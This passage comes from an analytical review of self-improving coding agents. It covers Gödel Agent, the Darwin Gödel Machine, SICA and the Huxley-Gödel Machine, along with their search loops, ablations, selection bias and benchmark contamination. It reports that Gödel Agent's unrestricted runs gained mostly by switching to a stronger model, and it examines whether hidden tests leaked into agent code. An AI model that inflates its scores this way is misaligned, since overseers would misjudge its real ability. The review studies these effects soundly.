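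Removing the tool for running code lowered the score to 57.1%, and removing the one for calling language models lowered it to 60.4%. Yin and colleagues consider these effects minimal, because the agent can write such tools itself. A loss of seven points may not be minimal, but single runs vary so much that it is hard to interpret.

Later designs restrict what the agent can break. Kakade, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Polaris*, built a Gödel agent for a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent turns failures into general strategies and makes small patches that people can audit, with conservative checks on each change. *Polaris* reports consistent gains on MGSM, DROP, GPQA and a creative writing benchmark. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, lets the model rewrite both the scaffold and the strategy for improving it, but freezes the outermost code that carries out those rewrites,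 so a bad edit to the strategy can't damage the code needed to repair it. However, the agent can never improve the frozen code, a limitation that Gödel Agent was meant to avoid.

### Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one answer is (7 − 8/8) × 4. Gödel Agent began with a policy that explained the game to a language model and asked for a solution. After failing six times to improve this policy, the agent replaced it with an ordinary search program, which raised accuracy to 100%. The program picks two of the numbers, replaces them with the result of an operation, and repeats until one number is left. There are at most 9,216 ways to do this, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

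The program is a clear improvement for someone who wants solutions to the Game of 24, because it is exact and takes almost no compute to run. But researchers use the game to test how well language models reason, and that test doesn't apply to a policy without a language model. The result shows that GPT-4o could recognize a problem suited to search and write a program to solve it, although the program works only for this game.

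In other runs, the agent kept using the language model, and its score rose from 4% to 78%, according to the project page. The largest gains came from checking answers with code, which added more than 10%, and trying again with the experience of earlier attempts, which added more than 15%. The agent also edited its improving procedure, I, adding more detailed error analysis, better logs and the ability to try several improvements in parallel. These edits are the clearest evidence that it used its power to change I, but Yin and colleagues did not measure how much they contributed to the score.

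Yin and colleagues also started the agent from policies of different quality, ranging from one designed to give answers in the wrong format to Tree of Thoughts, a known method that explores several branching lines of reasoning. Weaker policies improved more, but none overtook the results with Tree of Thoughts. They conclude that the models of the time had difficulty inventing anything better than the best published methods.

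### Calling a stronger model

The unrestricted version gained another 26.4 points on MGSM and 20.8 on GPQA. Yin and colleagues found that it improved mainly because the agent had begun calling stronger models, such as GPT-4o, to answer the questions. The agent had a tool for calling models and was not forbidden to use it this way, so this was a sensible way to pursue the goal it had been given.

The Gödel Agent's 90.6% on MGSM is weak evidence of self-improvement, because the agent had switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Every hand-designed agent in the comparison would also have scored higher with GPT-4o, and Hu and colleagues' ARC results had already shown that a change of model can matter more than the design. Yin and colleagues do not report the score needed for a useful comparison, that of GPT-4o with plain chain-of-thought. If that score were close to 90.6%, the agent's other edits would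 have added almost nothing.

The two episodes differ in how much the agent contributed. In the Game of 24, it wrote a program that solved the problem. In the unrestricted runs, most of the gain came from switching to a model that someone else had trained and that cost more per question. Both changes raised the score, so the score alone can't distinguish them. The constrained version allowed the comparison only because the researchers had ruled out a change of model in advance.

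Self-improvement can also add less when the agent starts with a newer model, because the starting score is already higher. Akbar, Qu and colleagues, in *From Frontier to Frugal*, ran the original Gödel Agent code with Qwen3-4B, a small model (4 billion parameters), as both the editor and the model inside the policy. On MGSM it started at 75.3%, already 11 points above Gödel Agent's final score with GPT-3.5, and finished at 76.6%. On MMLU it went from 77.1% to 79.7%. They partly attribute the small gains to the higher starting scores, but a small model may also be a worse editor than GPT-4o, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. They also had to instruct the agent to keep making changes until the last iteration, because small models tended to stop once the score looked satisfactory.

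### One program at a time

Gödel Agent develops a single running program. Each edit overwrites part of the previous version, and the next round starts from the result, even if the score has just fallen. The agent keeps a growing history of what it has tried, which accounts for most of its cost, and it can use this history to rebuild an earlier version. But it has no archive of working agents from which to start a second line of development. If an edit breaks the improvement procedure, the run ends. The six cycles on each benchmark were also separate, so a discovery in one could not help another.

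## How does the Darwin Gödel Machine produce and keep new agents?

When an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself, it edits a copy of its own code, and the original stays in the archive. A bad edit therefore wastes only one attempt, whereas in Gödel Agent it could end the run. Zhang and colleagues, who presented the system at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, put Darwin in the name because evolution also produces mutations without checking them in advance, and natural selection tests them afterward.

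A run produces 80 new agents, each from the same loop:

```
archive = [first agent and its score]

repeat until there are 80 new agents:
    parent = draw an agent from the archive
    issue  = o1 studies a task the parent failed and proposes one change
    child  = the parent makes that change in a copy of its own code
    score  = test the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well
    if the child can still edit code:
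        add the child and its score to the archive
```

On SWE-bench two copies of this loop run in parallel, and on Polyglot four.

### The first agent

The archive starts with a single agent, which has only the Bash tool and whole-file editor described earlier. The Bash tool has no internet access, but it can install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror. The tool's description includes a command for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file, so the agent can already read part of a file, though not through the editor.

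The agent receives one prompt with the location of some code, a problem to solve there, and instructions for running the tests. The language model then chooses a tool at each step until it considers the work finished. The scaffold does not check the result or start a second attempt.

When an agent modifies itself, the prompt points to its own code, so an agent with a better editor will use that editor the next time it works on itself.

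In the SWE-bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agent during both benchmark tasks and self-modification. In the Polyglot run, Claude powered only self-modification, and OpenAI's smaller o3-mini handled the benchmark tasks, which made the run faster. A Polyglot score therefore measures how well a scaffold works with o3-mini, while the agent's next self-modification depends on how well the scaffold works with Claude. This weakens the assumption that agents with better scores are better at modifying themselves.

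### Drawing a parent

Any agent in the archive can become a parent unless it has a perfect score. Its weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score as a fraction, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of drawing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Zhang and colleagues based the rule on Go-Explore, the earlier algorithm that returns to stored states.

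The first factor rises with the score along an S-shaped curve and equals one half at a score of 50%. The second factor, the "novelty bonus", is 1 for an agent with no working children, 1/2 for an agent with one, and 1/5 for an agent with four. Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Score α | Working children n | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
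| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system is almost three times as likely to draw B. C has about one chance in nine, with less than half of A's score. If A had no children, the chances would be 61% for A, 33% for B and 6% for C. The search therefore tends to start with the best agent and turn to others as that agent has more children. The preference for high scores is still strong, since A would need ten working children before its weight fell below C's.

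Children that can't edit code don't count toward n, so an agent that produces only such children keeps its full bonus, and the system may continue to select it as a parent.

The novelty bonus depends on how many working children an agent has, not on how unusual its design is, so two agents with almost identical code both receive the full bonus if neither has working children. Zhang and colleagues describe the new agents as "interesting", but no step in the loop checks whether they are. They suggest, as future work, keeping only the most interesting agents. A working child of a strong agent often has a similar score and enters the archive with a full bonus. The rule therefore moves the search away from a single agent much faster than from that agent's lineage.

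### From a failed task to a new agent

After the draw, a separate model, OpenAI's o1 in the experiments, analyzes the parent's logs and decides what the parent should change. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because they found that it reasoned better than the other models available. They sometimes describe the parent as analyzing its own logs, and they see no fundamental reason why it couldn't.

The prompt gives o1 the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. The record includes the original problem, a log of the agent's steps, the edits it submitted, and the hidden tests with their results. o1 summarizes what went wrong, lists possible improvements to the agent and chooses one. It then describes the improvement as a GitHub issue, clearly enough for a software engineer to implement it. The parent receives this issue and a suggestion for implementing it.

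The prompt asks for a change that would improve coding in general and rules out fixes for one project. It also includes design advice from the researchers, such as that tools should work on any repository and that the agent's code should not contain `while True` loops, which can leave it stuck. The Polyglot prompt adds warnings about formatting mistakes in tool definitions. As with Gödel Agent, people supplied some of the knowledge that guides the search.

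The parent then works on the issue as it would on a SWE-bench task, except that there are no hidden tests for the new feature. The parent may write its own tests, but the loop never checks whether the child implements the requested change. A child that doesn't can still enter the archive, and it can become a likely parent if its benchmark score is high.

### Testing the child in stages

On SWE-bench, the child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive then attempts another 140. On Polyglot, a child goes on to a set of 50 tasks only if it solves over 40% of the first 10.

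The main reason for the stages is cost. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that rate, testing all 80 new agents on all 500 tasks would have cost over $230,000. The actual run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost only about $5.

The later stages also make the score more reliable. For an agent that solves about 40% of tasks, the standard error is roughly 15 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. These errors also affect the choice of parents. If an agent that should score 40% happens to score 46%, its weight in the random draw rises by about half. The highest scores in an archive are the most likely to be inflated by luck, so it makes sense to run the extra tests on those agents. But an agent that scores 35% through bad luck isn't tested further, so its low score is never corrected.

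The choice of tasks introduces another bias, because the 200 tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and 153 of them are from Django, a framework for building websites. The first 10 are all from Django. The next 50 are half from Django and half from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, and the last 140 are from Django and Astropy, an astronomy library. Zhang and colleagues based the second stage on a smaller version of the benchmark that its designers meant to be representative, but a change that helped only with Django would still raise an agent's score almost as much as one that helped with every project.

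To enter the archive, a child must run and still be able to edit code, but it doesn't have to beat its parent. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) met this standard. The system discards the rest, because an agent that can't edit code can't produce children.

### What changed in the agents

The best agent in the SWE-bench run is six edits away from the first one. In order, these edits made the agent:

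1. reject its own solution if it is empty or changes only test files, and try again, with up to three attempts in all;
2. view a chosen range of lines in a file;
3. replace an exact piece of text with `str_replace`, instead of overwriting the file;
4. summarize the older part of a conversation that has become too long for the model;
5. collect up to three solutions, run the project's existing tests on each, and ask a model to choose the best;
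6. show each new attempt the earlier solutions and their test results, and ask the model to choose only when solutions tie for the best test score.

Sakana AI, which employs some of the researchers, describes the last feature in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* as a history of what the agent has tried and why it failed. In the code, the record of why an attempt failed is a test report, which the model has to interpret for itself.

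Some of the changes to the workflow connected code that the researchers had already written. The first agent's program imported a function for choosing between tied solutions and had methods for finding and running a project's tests, but it didn't use any of them when solving a task. The fifth edit usefully combined them in a loop.

The first edit treats a file as a test if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder. But Astropy keeps many of its tests inside the package, in files such as `astropy/table/tests/test_table.py`, and a solution that changed only that file would pass the check. The early stages of testing would probably not reveal this gap, because Astropy tasks appear only in the last stage, which few agents reach.

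The best Polyglot agent is four edits from its starting point and acquired similar features. It makes up to three attempts and reads the test results of the earlier ones, and its editor can replace text, insert lines and undo a change. A later edit made the test reports more detailed and added separate code for reading the output of Python, JavaScript and Rust tests.

Another edit in that lineage arguably made a tool worse. The `insert` command originally placed new text before the given line. The edit made it place text after that line but still required a line number of at least 1, so the command could no longer add text at the top of a file. The agent had other ways to add text there, and its descendants still did well. Since the system scores the whole agent, a lineage can keep a bad edit along with good ones.

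### Stepping stones in the SWE-bench run

Agent 24 introduced the `str_replace` command and scored 40.5%. An earlier attempt at a more precise editor, agent 6, scored only 23.3%.

The proposal that matches agent 24's code specified a command that replaces a piece of text only if that text occurs exactly once. The proposal that matches agent 6's code was less specific and called for edits by line or by "token" and a check that the surrounding code remained intact. (Zhang and colleagues appear to have printed the two proposals under each other's headings.) Agent 6 kept the old `edit` command and added several modes to it. Its token mode replaces every occurrence of a piece of text, so a change meant for one place can alter many. Its safety check compares the first three lines of the file before and after the edit, does the same for the last three, and rejects the edit if either group has changed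 too much. Adding a single line at the top of a file could trigger a rejection.

These faults are a plausible reason for the lower score, but agent 24 may also have done better because it had inherited the ability to view a range of lines, which agent 6's editor lacked. The case still shows the value of allowing more than one attempt at the same idea. If the system had dropped precise editing after agent 6, it would have lost one of its most useful features.

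Many later improvements built on agent 24, and the selection formula helps explain why. Before either agent had children, agent 24 was over four times as likely as agent 6 to become a parent. After four working children, its selection weight would be slightly below that of a childless agent 6. But the archive would then also contain those four children, which would start with a full novelty bonus and have `str_replace` unless they had removed it, so the lineage could keep growing even as agent 24 itself became a less likely parent.

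In the lineage that led to the best agent, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 each scored lower than their parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept both, whereas a system that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. A later descendant outperformed all its predecessors.

Sakana AI describes such low-scoring ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs. The dips in score don't establish this, because another lineage might have reached the same features without one. They show only that the best agent descended from agents that scored below their parents. A small dip could also be bad luck, since many agents attempted only 60 tasks. In that case, the lenient archive rule kept a good design that had a misleadingly low score.

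### What the agent cannot change

The agent can edit its own prompts, tools and workflow, but it has no control over:

- the weights of the language models;
- the formula for drawing parents;
- the rule for entering the archive;
- the benchmark tasks, their hidden tests and the stages of testing;
- the diagnosis step, in which o1 follows a fixed prompt.

Zhang and colleagues keep the program that runs the loop in `DGM_outer.py`, separate from the agent's main file, `coding_agent.py`. The line that names the agent's language model is in `coding_agent.py`, so an edit could in principle have switched to a different model, as Gödel Agent did in its unrestricted runs. None of the edits that led to the two best agents changed that line.

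The self-improvement procedure is only partly self-referential. The agent that carries out a change is a product of earlier changes, but the steps for choosing which agent to modify and what to change stay the same throughout the run. Gödel Agent could rewrite more of its own procedure.

Zhang and colleagues kept the selection and archive rules fixed because of their limited computing budget. Comparing two versions of an agent takes a set of benchmark tasks, but comparing two selection rules could take a whole run for each, and a run on SWE-bench costs about $22,000. They note that the loop is also code, so a coding agent could in principle edit it. *Hyperagents* identifies the fixed diagnosis step as a bottleneck and makes it editable, but its main experiments still use a fixed rule for choosing parents.

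## How much did the Darwin Gödel Machine improve, and what caused the gains?

In the SWE-bench run, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50.0%. In the Polyglot run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that Zhang and colleagues used to compare agents during the search. When they later tested the first and best agents on all 225 exercises, the first solved 14.2% and the best solved 30.7%.

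The best agent scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about the same on both sets. The drop more likely comes from how the search picks its winner than from the other exercises being harder, since harder exercises should have lowered the first agent's score too.

### Why the best score is too high

As with Meta Agent Search, the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. Zhang and colleagues ran every model at temperature 1.0, which adds to the noise.

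Suppose ten agents would each solve 32% of such exercises in the long run. On 50 exercises the standard error is about 6.6 points, and the highest of the ten scores will typically be about 42%. That agent's expected score on new exercises is still 32%. The effect is smaller if most exercises are either very easy or nearly impossible for all ten agents, because luck then decides fewer of them. The first agent wasn't picked for its score, so its score doesn't have this bias. The difference between the highest score and the first agent's score therefore overstates the improvement.

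Some of the 7.3 points may instead come from changes that suit the search exercises better than other exercises. The diagnosing model, o1, proposes each change after reading about a failure on one of the search exercises.

The full benchmark is only partly a new test, because it includes the 50 search exercises. The best agent solved 69 of all 225 exercises. If it solved 19 of the search exercises, as before, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. The same calculation gives 14.3% for the first agent. The score therefore rose by 24 points on the exercises used to choose the best agent and by about 14 points on the rest, where it still doubled.

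Zhang and colleagues report no similar check for SWE-bench, where they tested the best agent on 200 of the 500 tasks. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 50% on 200 tasks, this is about 3.5 points, so the 95% range around the best agent's score runs from about 43% to 57%. A gain of 30 points is far too large to be luck. Selection also probably inflated the gain less than on Polyglot, because agents qualified for the 200-task test on their first 60 tasks, which make up only 30% of the final score. The standard error on 60 tasks is about 6.5 points, but an agent that scored six points too high on them would gain less than two points on the 200. Choosing the best of the few agents that reached the 200-task test adds a little more bias.

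*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) also avoided this bias, as El and colleagues did, by choosing the agent on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Its method is related to the Darwin Gödel Machine but predicts how useful an edit will be before testing it. On Polyglot, it used 64 exercises to guide the search and 145 others for the final score, with results averaged over twelve runs. The score rose from 57.4% to 65.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 22.0% to 28.4% with GPT-4o. These gains are about half as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's on exercises outside its search set. However, the models, starting scaffold and search method all differed, so the gap isn't necessarily due to selection bias.

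### Which parts of the system mattered?

To find out what caused the gains, Zhang and colleagues ran three ablations, versions of the system that each had one part changed or removed. The Polyglot scores below are for the 50 search exercises, and the last column gives the share of new agents that could still edit code in the SWE-bench runs.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) | Working agents (%) |
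|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Always the best parent | 39.7 | 30.0 | not reported |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |

**Fixed modifier.** This version draws parents from an archive as usual, but the first agent makes every change. The full system scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench and 10 points higher on Polyglot, which shows how much the agents benefit from using their improved tools on their own code. The fixed modifier still raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 39.0%, so almost two-thirds of the full system's improvement didn't require self-modification. It made most of its progress early, then levelled off.

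The share of working agents is more direct evidence that the modified agents had become better at modifying code. With the same number of attempts, the fixed modifier produced 26 working agents and the full system produced 41. A plausible reason is that the first agent's editor rewrites whole files, which becomes more error-prone as the agents gain features and their files get longer.

One ablation keeps the archive and lets agents modify themselves, but always chooses the highest scorer as the parent. It imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA; Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). The full system beat it by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Of the three ablations, this is the cleanest test of open-ended exploration, because only the choice of parent differs from the full system.

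**No archive.** This version always modifies the latest agent that can still edit code, even if that agent's score has collapsed. It gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. The result shows how much progress suffers when the system can't return to an earlier agent after a bad edit, a weakness that Gödel Agent shares. It is weaker evidence for the value of low-scoring agents as stepping stones, because removing the archive also removed any preference for good agents. A version that kept only the best agent so far would have separated the two effects.

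### How reliable are the ablations?

On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the difference between two scores near 40% and 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the full system's lead of 10 or 11 points is about twice the standard error. On 50 Polyglot exercises, the standard error is about 9 points, roughly the size of the lead. These estimates cover chance variation in testing but not in the search, where one run may find a useful tool that another misses.

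Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot. The best agents averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. All three are well above the closest ablations, which scored 28.0% and 30.0%, so the lead is more convincing than it would be from a single run. But Zhang and colleagues give only one result for each ablation, and those scores might vary more. The three runs also used the same 50 exercises and took the highest score each time, so they share the upward bias. Their agreement shows that the search works consistently, but they would agree just as closely if every score were several points too high.

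Zhang and colleagues report only one SWE-bench run. Much of that run depended on one discovery, agent 24's `str_replace` command, which many later agents inherited. A second run might have found the command sooner or not at all, and the ablations might also have turned out differently if repeated.

Two other groups have since run versions of the system as a baseline for their own methods. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) built on the released code but used newer models. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 modified the agents and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. The score rose from 40.0% to 53.3% on the 60 tasks of the first two stages, a gain of eight tasks. On Polyglot, with two models from the Qwen3-Coder family, it rose from 20.3% to 27.1%. These percentages are consistent with 12 and 16 of the 59 different exercises in the first two stages, a gain of only four.

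These results show gains, as the original experiment did, but the gains are smaller, and selection and luck might explain them. Wang and colleagues also used a much smaller budget of 800 attempts at benchmark tasks, enough to test about 13 agents on 60 tasks each.

They ran SICA, which always chooses the best agent, under the same conditions as an independent comparison. SICA reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, two tasks behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 25.4% on Polyglot, one exercise behind, even though its SWE-bench run broke down after 360 attempts. The large advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for exploration did not appear here. That advantage may need a longer search to appear, since a strategy that keeps returning to weaker agents takes time to produce gains.

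The second group, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), wrote their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine for *Group-Evolving Agents*. Its score rose from 20.0% to 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 38.2% to 68.3% on Polyglot. But they switched models during the run. On SWE-bench, the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 40 iterations and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last 20. The final score therefore reflects both a better scaffold and a better model, as in Gödel Agent's unrestricted runs. Separating the two effects would require the starting agent's score with Sonnet 4.5.

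### Was the comparison fair on cost?

One run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the fixed-modifier and no-archive versions cost about $10,000 each, though all three made 80 new agents. The full system cost more partly because it succeeded more often. It produced 15 more working agents than either ablation, and testing those 15 on 60 tasks each cost roughly $5,000 in total. Its strongest agents were also run on the 140-task test.

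Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable, even at a higher price, to one that stalls and may never catch up. This is a good reply if the cheaper versions had stalled. The fixed modifier had levelled off by the end of its run, but Zhang and colleagues did not spend another $12,000 to see whether it would improve again. They also argue that companies pay expert engineers to build the leading coding agents, so a fair account of cost should include those salaries.

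Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, but note that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Still, the best SWE-bench agent gets up to three attempts at each task. Giving the first agent as many attempts and the same way of choosing between them would show how much of the 30-point gain comes from extra attempts rather than better tools.

### Do the gains carry over to other models?

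Sakana AI describes the improvements as "fundamental and broadly transferable". To test whether they transfer, Zhang and colleagues ran the first agent and the best agent with other language models, without further search. SWE-bench scores are for 200 tasks and Polyglot scores are for all 225 exercises.

| Benchmark | Model | First agent (%) | Best agent (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
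| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 |

The SWE-bench results support the claim well. The new scaffold helped both of the other models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained even more than the model used in the search. Although Claude 3.7 is newer than Claude 3.5, it scored no better with the first scaffold. That scaffold probably limited its score, and the search removed that limit.

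On Polyglot, by contrast, each Claude model solved only about three more exercises out of 225. That is a gain of about 1.3 percentage points, well below the standard error of about 3 points on each score. These results are just as consistent with no improvement, though Zhang and colleagues write that they suggest improvements that generalize across models. The Claude models still failed almost two-thirds of the exercises, so they had plenty of room to improve.

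With the best scaffold, o3-mini scored 30.7% on Polyglot, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original scaffold. Much of the Polyglot gain may therefore have come from fixing problems that o3-mini had with the original scaffold and Claude did not. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the selection process, in which every Polyglot score came from o3-mini.

### Do they carry over to other tasks?

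Zhang and colleagues also tested each run's best agent on the other benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. This is one of the strongest results in the paper. Selection could not have inflated the score, because Polyglot results played no part in choosing this agent, and it came within two points of the agent developed on Polyglot itself. Better editing and repeated attempts seem to help with both kinds of task.

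Transfer in the other direction was weak. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent, a difference of nine tasks out of 200, or about one standard error. A Polyglot exercise mostly requires writing one file, so a search on Polyglot does little to select for agents that are better at finding and fixing faults in a large project.

In another experiment, the system used only Polyglot's Python exercises during the search. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the run on all languages, and worse on the other languages. It still clearly beat both the first agent and the hand-built agent Aider on those other languages, so the improvements were not specific to Python. However, the test is not fully independent, because Polyglot often contains the same exercise in several languages. For example, an exercise about arithmetic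 questions in English appears in Rust, Java, JavaScript and Python among the 50 search exercises alone.

### Comparison with a human-built agent

In April 2025, OpenHands with its CodeAct v2.1 scaffold was the best open-source agent on SWE-bench Verified among those whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. It used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the same 200 tasks, OpenHands solved 51.0% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50.0%, a difference of two tasks. Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable and acknowledge that the best closed-source agents still scored higher.

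Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent so that improvement would be easy to see. The search then raised its score by 30 points, almost to the level of OpenHands, a scaffold that people had already built. That is impressive for an automatic search, although the researchers had helped by supplying unused testing functions and design advice. The result doesn't show that the system could improve an agent that was already as good as OpenHands.

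OpenHands scored 51.0% on the 200 tasks and 53.0% on the full benchmark. The smaller set draws on only three of the 12 projects, but it seems about as hard as the full benchmark, at least for this agent.

### Did the hidden tests leak into the agents?

Because o1 is given the hidden tests when it diagnoses a failure, its proposal could include information about the answer, and the parent could write that information into the child's code. The child would then do better on the same task without being better at programming.

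Zhang and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized answers or code fitted to particular tests. They add that the improvements often carried over to other tasks and models. In any case, copying the answer to one task would raise a 60-task score by less than two percentage points.

The transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is the best evidence against a serious leak, because knowing SWE-bench's tests doesn't help with a Polyglot exercise. The tests may still have had a subtler influence, since o1 can see from them which kinds of mistake lose points on these 200 tasks and then propose general features that happen to suit those tasks. Inspecting the code wouldn't reveal this, because each feature would look reasonable on its own. Withholding the tests from o1 or keeping some SWE-bench tasks out of the search would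 have reduced the concern, and keeping tasks out would also have corrected for selection bias.

### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's audit found two main kinds of faulty test that a correct repair can fail. Of the 138 difficult tasks it examined, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task description never mentions. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.

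Faulty tests lower every agent's score, so they don't explain the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%. Memorized answers, or "contamination", could have a larger effect. OpenAI gave four detailed examples of this, and all four tasks are among the 200 that Zhang and colleagues used. In one, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID and reproduced both the description and the fix. In another, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter called `edit_only` from Django's release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the task description did not explicitly ask for it.

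OpenAI tested newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its findings don't show what that model had memorized. But the repairs were already public when Anthropic trained it, and its training data may well have included some of them, so the 50.0% is an unreliable measure of how well the agent would repair unfamiliar software. The gain over the first agent and the comparison with OpenHands are more reliable, because all three agents used the same model. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete repair.

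Starting agents with newer models have also surpassed the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. In a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, a starting agent with only a Bash tool and GPT-5 mini solved 53.2% of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a higher share than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved of the 200 it was tested on. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the starting agent scored 50.8% on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. A better scaffold could still help a great deal. The paper's search method, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised that score to 93.3% without changing the model.

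## Is the highest-scoring agent the best one to build on?

A search that keeps an archive has to choose which agent to modify next. The simplest rule is to pick the best one so far. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) used this rule for their system SICA in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which appeared a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### SICA

In each round, SICA tests its newest agent and stores the results in the archive. The best agent so far then looks through the archive, thinks of an improvement and writes it into the code. "Best" means the highest utility, which on a single task is

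U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

SICA stops an agent after 300 seconds and halves its utility for that task. Half of the utility formula is based on low cost and speed, so an agent that gave up immediately on every task would still score almost 0.5.

The first agent was more elaborate than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It could hand work to sub-agents, and a second model checked every 30 seconds whether it was stuck, but it could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 and mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The agents added tools for editing part of a file and, in round 9, a tool for finding where a function or variable is defined. On 50 competition-style programming problems, the score rose only from 65% to 71%.

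Progress was uneven. Agent 12 solved 44% of the SWE-bench tasks, agent 13 solved only 27%, and agent 14 reached the peak of 53%. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, so the top agent may have scored highest just by chance.

Robeyns and colleagues report that SICA struggled to produce ideas that were both new and workable, and its later ideas were often variations on the first few. A run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to stay with it. The five-minute limit also lowered the early scores, so part of the gain came from working faster. SICA barely improved in a separate experiment with mathematics and science questions. The main agent often passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini, which was already good at such questions.

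### Do good agents have good descendants?

Wang and colleagues question an assumption behind both SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, that an agent with a high coding score is also a good one to modify. Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. (Julian Huxley wrote about clades in 1957.)

To test the assumption, they took the search trees from finished runs and recorded the score of each agent's best descendant. They then calculated how well that score matched the agent's own score, which was the prediction for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the pooled success rate of the agent's descendants, which was the prediction for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. To avoid predicting a result from itself, they left out the whole branch that contained the best descendant. The weighted correlations give more weight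 to predictions based on more test results.

| Search | Prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Other descendants | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicted its best descendant's score, accounting for 8% to 20% of the variation (the squared correlations).

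The comparison between the two predictions is less secure. Each row appears to come from a different search tree, and Wang and colleagues do not report how well an agent's own score worked as a predictor within the Huxley-Gödel Machine's tree. The pooled figure also uses results from the end of the run, when many descendants existed, whereas a search has to choose its parents earlier. The best descendant's score also depends partly on luck. Agents with more descendants have more chances of a high score, and a descendant that happened to attempt only a few easy tasks could set the maximum.

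Noise could also explain some of the mismatch. Even if an agent's true ability perfectly predicted how well its descendants perform, its score on 10 or 60 tasks would predict this less well. Pooling results from many related agents reduces this noise, so it might improve the correlation even if no agent had hidden potential. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Clade metaproductivity

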